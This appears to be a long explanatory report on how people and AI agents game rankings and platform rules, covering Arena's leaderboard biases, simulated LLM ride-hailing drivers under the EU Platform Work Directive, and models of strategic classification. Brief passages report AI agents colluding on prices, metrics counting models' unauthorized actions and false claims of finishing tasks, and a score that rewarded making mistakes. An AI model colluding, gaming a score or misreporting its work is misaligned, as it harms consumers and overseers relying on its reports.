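Choosing the highest score among 27 versions would add about 22 points through luck alone, which is probably too little to explain a drop of 30 places. Customization is more likely the main cause. The score of 1417 may have been a fair measure of the experimental version, but users could not get that version. It was as if an Amazon seller had sent reviewers a better product than the one it shipped to customers.

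### Length, headings and emoji

Customizing a model for voters can pay off because they respond to how an answer looks as well as what it contains. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called *style control*. It covers four features: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The adjustment adds a term to the rating formula:

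log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + b × (style of A − style of B).

The log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's, and the scores here are on a smaller scale than the published ones. The software estimates *b*, the effect of style, from the same votes as the scores. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but A's are longer, and this adds 0.25 to its log-odds. A then wins 56% of the time and leads by 43 points in the ordinary ranking. With style control, the two models tie. (The 0.25 is invented.)

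Arena reported that the adjustment dropped two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

These shifts are good evidence that voters prefer some styles, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some answers may be long because they cover more, and for those the adjustment removes some real quality along with the padding. An experiment that showed voters the same content in two formats would better separate the effects of style and content.

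Style control also adjusts only for features that Arena measures. In 2025 Arena noticed that recent models had become more emotionally expressive, so it added emoji count and tone to the adjustment. A developer could still switch to something unmeasured, such as flattering the user.

By August 2025 the adjustment for style seems to have been standard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that month a decision to return the web search leaderboard to unadjusted scores, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena found two further biases in comparisons that it had inserted into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding terms to the formula.

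### The rules in late 2026

Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. Its original promise covered only developers who tested more than ten models at once. The policy leaves open whether the private votes still count once the label is removed. If they do, the score will still be slightly inflated by luck. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights votes so that showing one model more often doesn't distort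 the scores.

Arena's rules now cover the Llama 4 problem. Arena lists only models that the public can use. A developer that wants a score for a model it releases early on Arena must promise general release within two weeks and confirm in writing that the early and public models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but the October version no longer includes this option.

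A developer can still get several chances at a high rank by releasing near-identical models under different names. Hays and colleagues prove that this helps the developer when a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of leading a ranking the developer cares about. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the rating formula predicts, so the advantage doesn't depend on any flaw in how people vote.

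Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than one that its developer placed above it. Suppose two identical models score 1,069 and 1,052 by chance. If the developer put the luckier one on top, its best score is 1,069. If it put the other on top, both models get 1,052. The developer can't tell in advance which will be lucky, so its best score averages 1,060.5, the same as if it had submitted one model. The rule doesn't require testing whether two models are copies. However, a developer that doesn't know which of its models is better may rank them wrongly and lower a good one's score.

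Voters can be dishonest too. Fleisig and colleagues found that strategic voting could raise the rank of nearly every model they tested, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing very few votes can change which models rank highest. Casting a false vote doesn't require a purchase, unlike posting a fake Amazon review. Arena filters out votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual, which should catch careless manipulation more easily than careful manipulation.

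### Who owns Arena and who pays it

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. The investors include Lightspeed Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures and a16z, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June, which Constantin attributes to its paid evaluation service in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena has sold this service to AI developers and other companies since September 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

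Arena therefore earns money from companies that it ranks. Like Uber and Amazon, it has mixed motives, because strict rules could annoy its customers but a ranking that nobody trusted would be of little use to them. This makes outside checks more important, though it isn't evidence of bias. Arena has published its ranking software and releases part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the results but can't reproduce the whole leaderboard.

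The company now also measures things other than preference. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on signals from longer tasks, such as whether users download the files a model produces. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

Agent Arena's score for "steerability" originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model could earn credit only after making a mistake, so making more mistakes gave it more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge.

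### Does a high rank predict quality elsewhere?

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes, with rankings by an AI judge. The voters and the judge put about 71% to 77% of pairs of models in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.43 to 0.54), depending on which model served as the common opponent. Guessing would give 50%. The judge's rankings barely changed with the choice of opponent, so most of the disagreement is between the judge and the voters.

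That agreement is much weaker than the 98.6% correlation with Arena that Singh and colleagues cite for ArenaHard. But the two figures use different statistics and probably different models, and agreeing on the order of models is easier when they are far apart. We can't tell from either figure whether the voters or the judge is right when they disagree, because AI judges have their own biases.

Voters may also be unable to spot an answer's flaws. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reviews research finding that voters mainly reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly penalize errors, dishonesty or unsafe advice. People asking about an unfamiliar topic can judge whether an answer is clear, but often can't tell whether it is correct. A better test of the ranking would randomly assign models to people doing real tasks and check whether people with higher-ranked models got more of the work right.

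## Drivers' AI agents and the disclosure of platform rules

Platform operators often keep their formulas secret because they expect people who know a rule to game it. European law now requires labour platforms to explain their rules to workers in plain language, and an AI assistant can read these explanations as easily as a driver can. In a 2026 simulation, AI agents acting for ride-hailing drivers did more of what the platform asked after reading its rules, though the simulation gave them few ways to game them.

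### What platforms must tell workers

The law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organize people's work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Ride-hailing and food delivery are the obvious examples. Article 9 requires these platforms to tell workers which decisions their systems make or support. For each kind of decision, a platform must also explain:

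- the main parameters the system takes into account
- the relative importance of those parameters
- how a worker's own behaviour influences the decision.

These decisions include the pricing of individual jobs, so the rule covers surge pay. Platforms must give every worker a concise explanation by the first working day, and again before any change that affects working conditions. Workers can also ask for a detailed version. The right extends to self-employed drivers, who are the most likely to switch their apps on and off as they please.

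Platforms don't have to publish their formulas. The directive requires them to disclose only their parameters and logic, according to a legal analysis by Rosin and Parviainen that Wang and Fielbaum cite. Uber might therefore have to tell drivers that the surge rises when fewer of them are online, but not how many cents each log-off adds.

The European Union says in the directive's preamble that workers often can't find out how the algorithms work or how their behaviour affects them. Uber drivers in New York and London complained about this in 2017.

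Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

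*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft the day before the deadline. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss deadlines, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delaying a directive on whistle-blowers. For now, the European Commission is only urging late governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

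Because of these delays, nobody can yet compare how real drivers behave before and after disclosure. The evidence so far comes from simulations and theory.

### Language models as drivers

Wang and Fielbaum used a language model to control each simulated driver and told it to maximize that driver's net income. In one condition, they told the agents that the platform set fares and sent offers, but not how. In the other, they also gave the agents six paragraphs of rules, written to the standard of Article 9.

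An agent could accept or refuse passengers and *relocation offers*, which pay a driver to move to another zone without a passenger. Otherwise it could wait or drive somewhere else unpaid. Fares rose with the shortage of drivers in a zone. For example, if a zone had 20 requests and 15 drivers idle or about to arrive, the shortage was 25% and fares were 25% above the base rate. The platform kept 30% of each fare.

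The smaller of the two settings had ten drivers and three zones in a line, from a residential area to a business district. The larger used Manhattan's road network, with 500 drivers, 29 zones and about 52,000 requests sampled from taxi records for one Wednesday in March 2016. Most of the agents ran on TypeSafe AI's Jev, an inexpensive model that picks from a list of options. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 served as a check in the small setting. Both models answered every question correctly on a multiple-choice test of the rules.

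### Two ways to move idle drivers

The researchers compared two policies for deciding where to send relocation offers.

The *reactive* policy counts the requests each zone has just lost because no driver was available, then sends one idle driver for each, keeping total travel time as short as possible. The *forecasting* policy predicts requests for the next half hour and plans moves to maximize the platform's expected commission minus what it pays drivers to relocate. In Manhattan both policies made a new plan every ten minutes and paid the same rate per kilometre.

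When every driver obeyed, the reactive and forecasting policies earned the platform almost the same profit. But the reactive policy made 2,508 relocations a day, compared with 1,016 under the forecasting policy. It also served more requests, 57.8% compared with 51.2%.

The table shows what happened in Manhattan when AI agents took over all 500 drivers. Amounts are per day, and driver income figures are approximate.

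| | All drivers obey | AI agents, rules hidden | AI agents, rules disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactive policy** | | | |
| Offers declined | 0% | 78% | 25% |
| Paid for relocations | $15,600 | $8,000 | $11,400 |
| Platform profit | $136,500 | $148,000 | $142,600 |
| Income per driver | $592 | $595 | $592 |
| **Forecasting policy** | | | |
| Offers declined | 0% | 81% | 27% |
| Paid for relocations | $3,300 | $2,100 | $2,700 |
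| Platform profit | $136,600 | $151,000 | $151,300 |
| Income per driver | $520 | $571 | $576 |

Agents given the platform's rules declined about a quarter of relocation offers, compared with about 80% for agents without them. This cost the platform 3.7% of its profit under the reactive policy and nothing under the forecasting one.

### Why disclosure cost the reactive policy money

When the rules were hidden, agents often turned down a relocation offer and later moved without pay. About 930 of these unpaid moves a day followed routes for which the reactive policy had planned to pay someone, so the platform got part of its plan carried out for free. Once the agents knew the rules, they accepted the paid offers.

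The paid moves also brought in little extra business. The average fare was $16.70 when all drivers obeyed, which gave the platform a commission of about $5. Under the reactive policy, informed agents accepted offers that paid $5.90 on average, so the platform lost money on a relocation unless it led to more than one extra trip. Under the forecasting policy, the average accepted offer cost $3.

Timing made this worse. Almost half of the reactive policy's extra payments came after 8 p.m., when the policy was still sending drivers to zones that had lost requests during the evening peak. By the time the drivers arrived, few new passengers were asking for rides.

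The platform spent more on relocations under the reactive policy than under the forecasting policy. Each extra dollar brought in 99 cents of extra commission when all drivers obeyed, 51 cents with uninformed agents, and only one cent with informed agents.

None of this is gaming, because a driver who accepts a relocation offer goes where the operator asked. The reactive policy lost money because it used past requests as a guide to future ones, and disclosure led more drivers to relocate on that basis.

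The informed agents hardly profited from their knowledge. Their income fell by $2.80 a day under the reactive policy and rose by $4.70 under the forecasting one. Both changes are below 1% and come from a simulation of a single day, so they deserve little weight.

### How general is the "win-win-win"?

Wang and Fielbaum found that, under the forecasting policy, self-interested agents raised driver income, platform profit and the share of requests served by about 10–12% each, compared with drivers who always obeyed. They call this a "win-win-win". The gains appeared with and without disclosure, so they came from letting drivers decide for themselves.

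The baseline for this comparison is also weak. The forecasting policy sent few offers and left many obedient drivers waiting in quiet zones, so the agents had plenty to improve. Even after this improvement, informed drivers earned 2.6% less than under the reactive policy, and the platform served a slightly smaller share of requests. The platform has good reason to prefer the forecasting policy, but drivers and passengers have less reason to.

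The result did not hold in the small setting. Under the forecasting policy there, drivers represented by either language model earned less and served fewer passengers than obedient drivers. When the rules were hidden, Claude Haiku 5.5 served only 29.7% of requests, about half as many as obedient drivers did.

Disclosure helped more in the small setting. It raised driver income with both models under both policies, and raised the share of requests served by 10 to 18 percentage points. After reading the rules, the agents wasted less time on unpaid moves. The platform's profit rose in three of the four combinations of model and policy, and fell with Jev under the reactive policy.

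### When one driver's gain is another's loss

The researchers also simulated Manhattan with only some drivers using AI. With 100 AI drivers, 400 obedient drivers and the platform's rules hidden, the reactive policy earned each AI driver an extra $20.80 a day and cost each obedient driver $4.50. The AI drivers together gained about $2,100 a day and the obedient drivers lost $1,800, so the effect among drivers was nearly zero-sum. Under the forecasting policy, each AI driver gained $87.10 and each obedient driver gained $2.

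The difference depends on whether a driver who moves finds a passenger whom no other driver would have served. The reactive policy already sends many drivers to busy zones. An AI driver who goes there mostly takes trips from those drivers, and each unpaid move added only 0.13 to 0.27 trips to the whole market.

The forecasting policy left more passengers unserved and more drivers stranded. In the last hour of the day, about 40% of obedient drivers were waiting more than half an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of AI drivers. An AI driver who left a quiet zone could therefore pick up a passenger who would otherwise have gone without a ride. Under this policy, each unpaid move added 0.82 to 1.40 trips.

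Each driver gains less from AI as more drivers use it. When all 500 used it, the gain per driver fell to between $51 and $56 a day under the forecasting policy and to at most $3 under the reactive one. Drivers under the reactive policy would then be much like two sellers who both buy points to compete for one slot, although the AI is far cheaper, at less than five cents per driver for a day's decisions at the prices the researchers paid. Drivers could therefore adopt these agents widely even where the agents mostly just take passengers from other drivers.

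### Did the agents have a chance to game?

The simulation provides little evidence about the best-known way to game a surge price, where drivers log off together, because its agents could not go offline or talk to each other. Passengers also accepted any fare, and the agents had no memory beyond the recent history in each prompt.

Agents in the small setting had one opportunity to game fares, and the rules they were given described it. Refusing a passenger could raise the next fare in the zone, because the platform did not count a driver who had refused. The agents almost never tried it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a driver who refuses gives up a guaranteed fare and goes to the back of the queue, while other drivers can collect the higher fare first. A driver at an airport has just as little reason to log off alone.

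The wording of the rules may also explain part of the result. In the Manhattan version, the agents read that a relocation offer "always pays more than the drive costs". This gives them a direct reason to accept, and Article 9 doesn't require a platform to say it. Wang and Fielbaum cite research by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, who found that people play the same mechanism differently depending on how it is described. Repeating the experiment without that assurance about pay would show how much of the change came from the rules themselves.

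AI agents might coordinate without talking to each other if many drivers used the same model. Wang and Fielbaum measured how often drivers in the same zone made the same move at the same time, beyond what chance would produce. At 8 p.m. the excess was about 9 percentage points when the rules were hidden and 19 to 23 when they were disclosed, partly because drivers also moved more under disclosed rules. The drivers did not intend to act together. A driver deciding whether to log off has to guess what the others will do, which is easier if they all use the same assistant.

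Other experiments give mixed signals about whether such agents would collude. Wang and Fielbaum summarize several of them:

- Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that GPT-4 agents that set prices charged more than the competitive level when they could keep notes from one period to the next.
- Akata and colleagues (2025) found that language models do well in repeated games that reward self-interest but badly in games that require coordination.
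- Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave agents the rules of matching systems in which lying never pays. The agents mostly told the truth, but strayed from it more often as the rules became more complex.
- In a marketplace experiment that Anthropic ran in 2026, people let AI agents trade for them, and stronger models systematically got better deals.

The first result is the most worrying for platforms, because a real assistant would probably keep notes. The third shows that agents can misunderstand a complicated rule, since they gain nothing by misreporting in such a system. None of these experiments gave agents a real platform's written rules that they could manipulate for profit, so whether AI agents would exploit such rules is still largely untested.

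### What else the directive changes for log-offs

The drivers at Reagan airport already knew that logging off raised surge prices, so they would have learned little from a plain-language explanation of the platform's rules. Other parts of the directive may matter more.

Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other, and forbids monitoring what the workers write. The European Union reasons, sensibly, that platform workers have no shared workplace where they can meet and defend their interests. But drivers who can message each other can also agree on when to log off, and be more confident that others will join in. Drivers have long had forums and group chats, so the effect may be small.

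Article 7 also limits how a platform can detect log-offs. It bans collecting personal data about workers while they are neither working nor offering to work. A platform could still see that 100 drivers had logged off within a minute, but it probably could not record that they were all still in the airport parking lot.

The directive may complicate the most promising remedy, a temporary freeze on logging back on. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict a worker's account, and the preamble defines a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account. An automatic freeze of a few minutes might count as a restriction, though a platform could argue that a waiting time that applies to everyone is part of how the app works and restricts no particular account. No court has yet had reason to decide the question.

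### The case for and against secret rules

Most firms that keep their algorithms secret argue that people can't game rules they don't know. Research on job interviews offers some support for this. *From Opacity to Transparency* argues that explaining an algorithm may reduce applicants' stress but may also encourage them to put on an act. In the Manhattan simulation, hiding the reactive policy was worth $5,400 a day to the platform.

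But in that simulation, the platform would have earned still more by switching to the forecasting policy and disclosing it, so secrecy helped mainly because the existing rule was poor.

Secrecy can also backfire, because people who don't know a rule will guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study firms that sort people into two groups, such as a bank that approves or denies loans. They define the *price of opacity* as

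price of opacity = error rate when applicants guess the rule − error rate when they know it.

A positive price means the firm makes fewer mistakes if it publishes its rule. Suppose, for example, that applicants' honest credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that those with at least 50 will repay and the rest won't. Anyone can add up to 20 points by gaming, such as by holding extra credit cards. A bank that expects this sets its bar at 70. If it publishes the bar, everyone with an honest score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

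Suppose the bar is secret and applicants guess that it is 68. Those who can raise their scores to 68 stop there, and those who already have 68 or 69 do nothing. The bank then rejects everyone with an honest score between 50 and 70, a fifth of all applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The guess was only two points too low, but the price of opacity is 20 percentage points because so many applicants ended up just below the real bar.

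Secrecy can also help the bank. Suppose the bank mistakenly sets its bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, people with honest scores of 40 to 50 raise their scores to 60 and get loans they won't repay. If the bar is secret and they guess 70, they don't try, and the bank avoids the losses. Secrecy offsets the bank's mistake here only because the applicants happened to guess too high.

Secrecy is also unfair when some people can guess the rules better than others. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that it did the most harm to people with few social connections, who have fewer acquaintances' results to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) similarly describes how unequal access to past decisions leads to unfair outcomes between groups. Drivers who share a parking lot have a similar advantage over those who work alone.

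If agents learn from past rules, hiding the current one can hurt the platform for a long time. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study agents who respond to a weighted average of earlier rules. In the worst case, secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or tenfold when γ is 0.9. A γ closer to 1 means that agents give more weight to older rules. A typical operator would probably see a much smaller increase.

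In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) model a firm that uses an algorithm to choose whom to hire. They find that transparency benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions and in some cases makes the algorithm's predictions more accurate. Accuracy can improve when applicants respond to disclosure by learning the skills the firm values, as well as by gaming the algorithm. Applicants are not always better off. Carnegie Mellon University notes that the study did not address other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

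These models don't show that every rule should be public, because they assume that each person responds alone, and drivers who log off together change the price for everyone. It also matters how much detail the platform discloses. Drivers who know that a zone's fare rises with its shortage of drivers can go where passengers need them without knowing the formula. JPMorgan's traders, by contrast, needed the formula for make-whole payments, because their profit depended on how it treated a plant that had returned to its minimum output.

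## Mathematical models of gaming and of rules that limit it

Even when agents know a rule, the operator can limit gaming by making the rule less rewarding to game. Mathematical models can show how much to reduce the reward. In the simplest model, the operator does best by giving a score less weight than a fit to the operator's own data would give it.

### A score that mixes quality with gaming ability

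*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives each agent two traits that the operator can't see. The natural score *h* is the score the agent would show if nothing depended on it, and the gaming ability *g* is how easily the agent can raise its score. For an Amazon seller, *h* might be the average rating from genuine buyers, and *g* the seller's readiness to buy fake ratings. The operator wants to know *h* but sees only the displayed score *x*.

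The operator estimates *h* as *bx* plus a constant, and the agent's reward equals this estimate. The weight *b* is therefore also what the agent earns for each extra point. Raising the score from *h* to *x* costs the agent (x − h)² / (2g), so each added point costs more than the last. The next point costs (x − h) / g and earns *b*. The agent stops when the two are equal, which gives

x = h + bg.

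Suppose seller A has a natural score of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, while seller B has 5 and 3. If gaming ability has a weight of 1, A's displayed score is 7 and B's is 8, so the worse seller ranks first. With a weight of 0.4, A's displayed score is 6.4 and B's is 6.2, so A ranks first. The lower weight corrects the order because it reduces B's score more than A's.

To find the best weight, the operator needs to know how far its estimate misses. Substituting the agent's score into the estimate gives an error of b²g − (1 − b)h plus a constant, which the operator can set so that the errors average zero. If *h* and *g* are independent,

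mean squared error = (1 − b)² × variance of h + b⁴ × variance of g.

The first part comes from underrating real differences between agents, and the second comes from gaming. A higher weight worsens the second part in two ways, because it leads agents to add more points and makes each of those points count for more.

If both variances are 1, the error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. An operator that ignores the score (b = 0) has an error of 1. An operator that takes the score at face value (b = 1) has no error before anyone games, because *x* equals *h*. Once agents respond, its error rises to 1, the same as if it had ignored the score.

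The average amount of gaming doesn't appear in the formula. If every agent has a gaming ability of 5 and the weight is 1, each adds five points to its score, and the operator can subtract five to recover each natural score exactly. Gaming loses information only when some agents do more of it than others. Equal gaming is still wasteful, since each agent here spends 2.5 without gaining on the others. An agent that stopped alone would be worse off, because it would save 2.5 and lose 5.

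### Why it helps to commit to a lower weight

An operator that notices the gaming might fit a new weight to the scores agents now show. If agents are responding to a weight of *b*, the weight that best predicts *h* from their scores is 1 / (1 + b²). An operator that starts at 1 would move to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle at 0.68, where refitting changes nothing and the error is 0.32. This weight and the agents' response to it form a Nash equilibrium.

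The operator can reduce the error to 0.29 by choosing b = 0.59, the weight that minimizes (1 − b)² + b⁴, and keeping it fixed. The table divides each error into the part that gaming has made unavoidable and the part that comes from using the wrong weight for the scores agents show.

| Weight | Unavoidable given the gaming | From using the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
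| 0.59 (commit) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (keep refitting) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (face value) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces gaming enough to remove 0.06 of error, and adds only 0.03 by underusing the scores. Because 0.68 is already the best weight for the scores, lowering it slightly adds almost no error from underuse but immediately reduces gaming.

However, the operator has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though refitting it to agents' responses to that weight would give 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.26 at first, but raise it to 0.37 once agents had adjusted. The gain from commitment is also modest, because most of the improvement over taking scores at face value comes from refitting the weight, with or without commitment.

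Committing to a lower weight is harder in a competitive market. A bank that gives credit scores less weight than its data justify will lose out to rivals that don't, so Frankel and Kartik expect markets with many lenders or colleges to end up at the refitting weight. Google or Amazon has enough market power to keep its weight below that level on its own.

The result also depends on *g* and *h* being independent. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that sellers who buy reviews also cut corners on quality, which would make *g* high where *h* is low. If gaming is slight, the best weight can then exceed 1, because worse sellers add more points, which narrows the gaps between scores, and the operator has to widen them again. If gaming is as strong as in the example above, the best weight is lower than it would be if *g* and *h* were independent. An operator that doesn't know how gaming ability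 relates to quality could therefore adjust the weight in the wrong direction.

### All-or-nothing rules

Many rules have only two outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced a model of such rules in 2016, called *strategic classification*. The operator publishes a rule, and each agent then changes its features if acceptance is worth more than what the agent gives up to make the change. Agents who already qualify or fall too far short change nothing. In a simple case, a bank raises its passing score from 50 to 70 because every applicant can add 20 points.

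That bank made no mistakes because everyone could game equally well. Hardt and colleagues likewise assume that the operator knows the cost of gaming and that it is the same for all agents. Suppose instead that half the applicants can add 10 points to their scores and the other half 30, while those with honest scores of at least 50 still repay. Any bar from 60 to 80 now misjudges 10% of applicants. At 60, the mistakes are all loans to people in the second group who won't repay. Raising the bar replaces these with refusals of people in the first group who would repay, until at 80 all the mistakes are refusals.

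Even with known costs, the best rule can be hard to find. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) notes that Hardt and colleagues proved the general problem NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Hardt's group did find an efficient method for some kinds of cost.

Another option is to replace a strict cutoff with some randomness in who gets accepted. Braverman and Garg, whom Frankel and Kartik cite, argue that this can improve accuracy and reduce spending on gaming. If the chance of a loan rises gradually with the score, applicants near the former cutoff gain less from a few extra points. But two applicants with the same score could then get different answers, and the one refused might reasonably resent it.

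### When refitting never settles

Many operators deal with gaming by refitting their rules from time to time, a practice Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed in 2020. They call a prediction *performative* if using it changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers down another road. A rule is *stable* if refitting it to the data it produces gives the same rule, and *optimal* if it has the lowest error after people have responded to it. In the example above, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal.

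Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles on a stable rule if people respond weakly enough to small changes in the rule and the errors rise steeply enough as the rule moves away from its best setting. Their proof doesn't require knowing how much money or effort gaming takes, or even whether the data changed because of gaming.

Under Frankel and Kartik's formulas, repeated refitting settles on a stable weight only if the standard deviation of gaming ability across agents is less than twice that of natural scores. If it is three times as large, the operator ends up alternating between weights of 0.87 and 0.13. Once agents respond, the error alternates between 5.2 and 0.76, compared with 1 if the operator ignored the score. Committing to a weight of one-third would keep the error at 0.56.

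Refitting can also be very slow. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) simulated a rule based on three behaviours. The most informative behaviour was also the easiest to fake, and each refit used the data from all earlier rounds.

| Rule | Error if nobody responds | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Refitted once | 3.3 | 626 |
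| Refitted 3 times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Refitted 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Refitted 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Designed for gaming from the start | 9.2 | 1.94 |

When the operator refitted using only the latest round, the rule swung back and forth without settling. The researchers chose this example to show how badly standard methods can fail, so its numbers don't indicate how most systems behave. It does show the danger of judging a rule on old data, since the standard rule looks best in the first column and is by far the worst in the second.

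The last row shows a *strategy-robust* rule, which extends the idea of a lower weight to many behaviours. It predicts how far people will shift each one and moves weight to those that are costly to fake, so it needs an estimate of the costs. With estimates that were twice the true values and ignored how faking one behaviour affects the cost of faking another, the method's error was 10.8. Two rounds of refitting reduced the error to 2.5, so even a poor estimate was a much better starting point than none.

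### Paying people in Kenya to game an app

The same researchers tested strategy-robust rules in Kenya, in what they believe is the first field experiment of its kind. Many lenders there use apps that score applicants by how they use their phones, and about 27% of adults had an outstanding loan of this type at the time of the study. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they instead paid people whom an app classified as, for example, high earners.

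The study enrolled 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded when they called and texted but not what they said. A survey and a reasoning test provided the facts that the app would later be used to predict.

The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to fake. Each week the app randomly assigned people either to ordinary use or to a reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each evening text. Focus groups had already worked out the best tricks, and staff discussed these with participants when they joined. One extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to fake than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability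 found faking behaviour an estimated 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

The researchers used these measurements to build a standard rule and a strategy-robust rule for each trait. Participants could then earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had the trait. The researchers randomly assigned both the rule and whether people could see it (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix). Some people learned only which trait the app was looking for. Others saw the formula in plain language, for example 200 shillings minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. They could also move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn.

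In the 2025 version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosing the formula made the standard rules perform 23% worse and the robust rules, which allow for gaming, 9.3% worse. The robust rules therefore avoided 59% of the loss in performance. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss. The experiment is good evidence that allowing for gaming helps, but it gives only a rough estimate of the benefit.

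It provides less evidence about how useful such scores are. In the 2020 version, rules based on three behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence, although they did much better at predicting overall phone activity. People also had just a week to respond to each offer and about $10 at stake. Borrowers who depend on a loan would probably search longer for easy tricks and share them.

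Paying hundreds of people to game a score is expensive, so the researchers also surveyed people about how they would respond to rewards. The 2026 appendix uses the cost estimates from the experiment to predict how well rules based on the survey answers would work.

| Rule for guessing income | Predicted error, formula hidden | Predicted error, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
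| Robust, costs from the survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |
| Robust, costs from the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |

When the rules were disclosed, the survey provided about four-fifths of the full experiment's benefit for income and none for intelligence, though disclosure did little harm to the intelligence rule anyway. These are predictions from the researchers' model, not results from people who faced the survey-based rules.

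An even easier method is to imagine, before adopting a metric, how people could game it, which Manheim (2020) calls "pre-gaming" in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. He also discusses secrecy, randomization, the use of several metrics, and choosing the metric only after people have acted. These methods have drawbacks. People can't easily prepare for a metric they learn about afterwards, but they also can't use it to learn in advance what the operator wants, and they may not trust it.

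### Real work on the wrong task

In the models so far, any change in behaviour is worthless. But a signal can also lead people to do real work on what the operator measures and neglect the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this *multitask* problem in 1991 for an employee with several duties.

Suppose a courier has ten units of attention to divide between speed, which the platform measures, and care, which it can't see. The first unit of care gives the courier satisfaction worth about $10, and each further unit gives about $1 less than the one before. The courier shifts a unit of attention from care to speed whenever the bonus for doing so is worth more than the satisfaction lost. Customers want both, and the value they get is speed multiplied by care.

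| Bonus per unit of speed | Speed | Care | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| $5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $8 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| $10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

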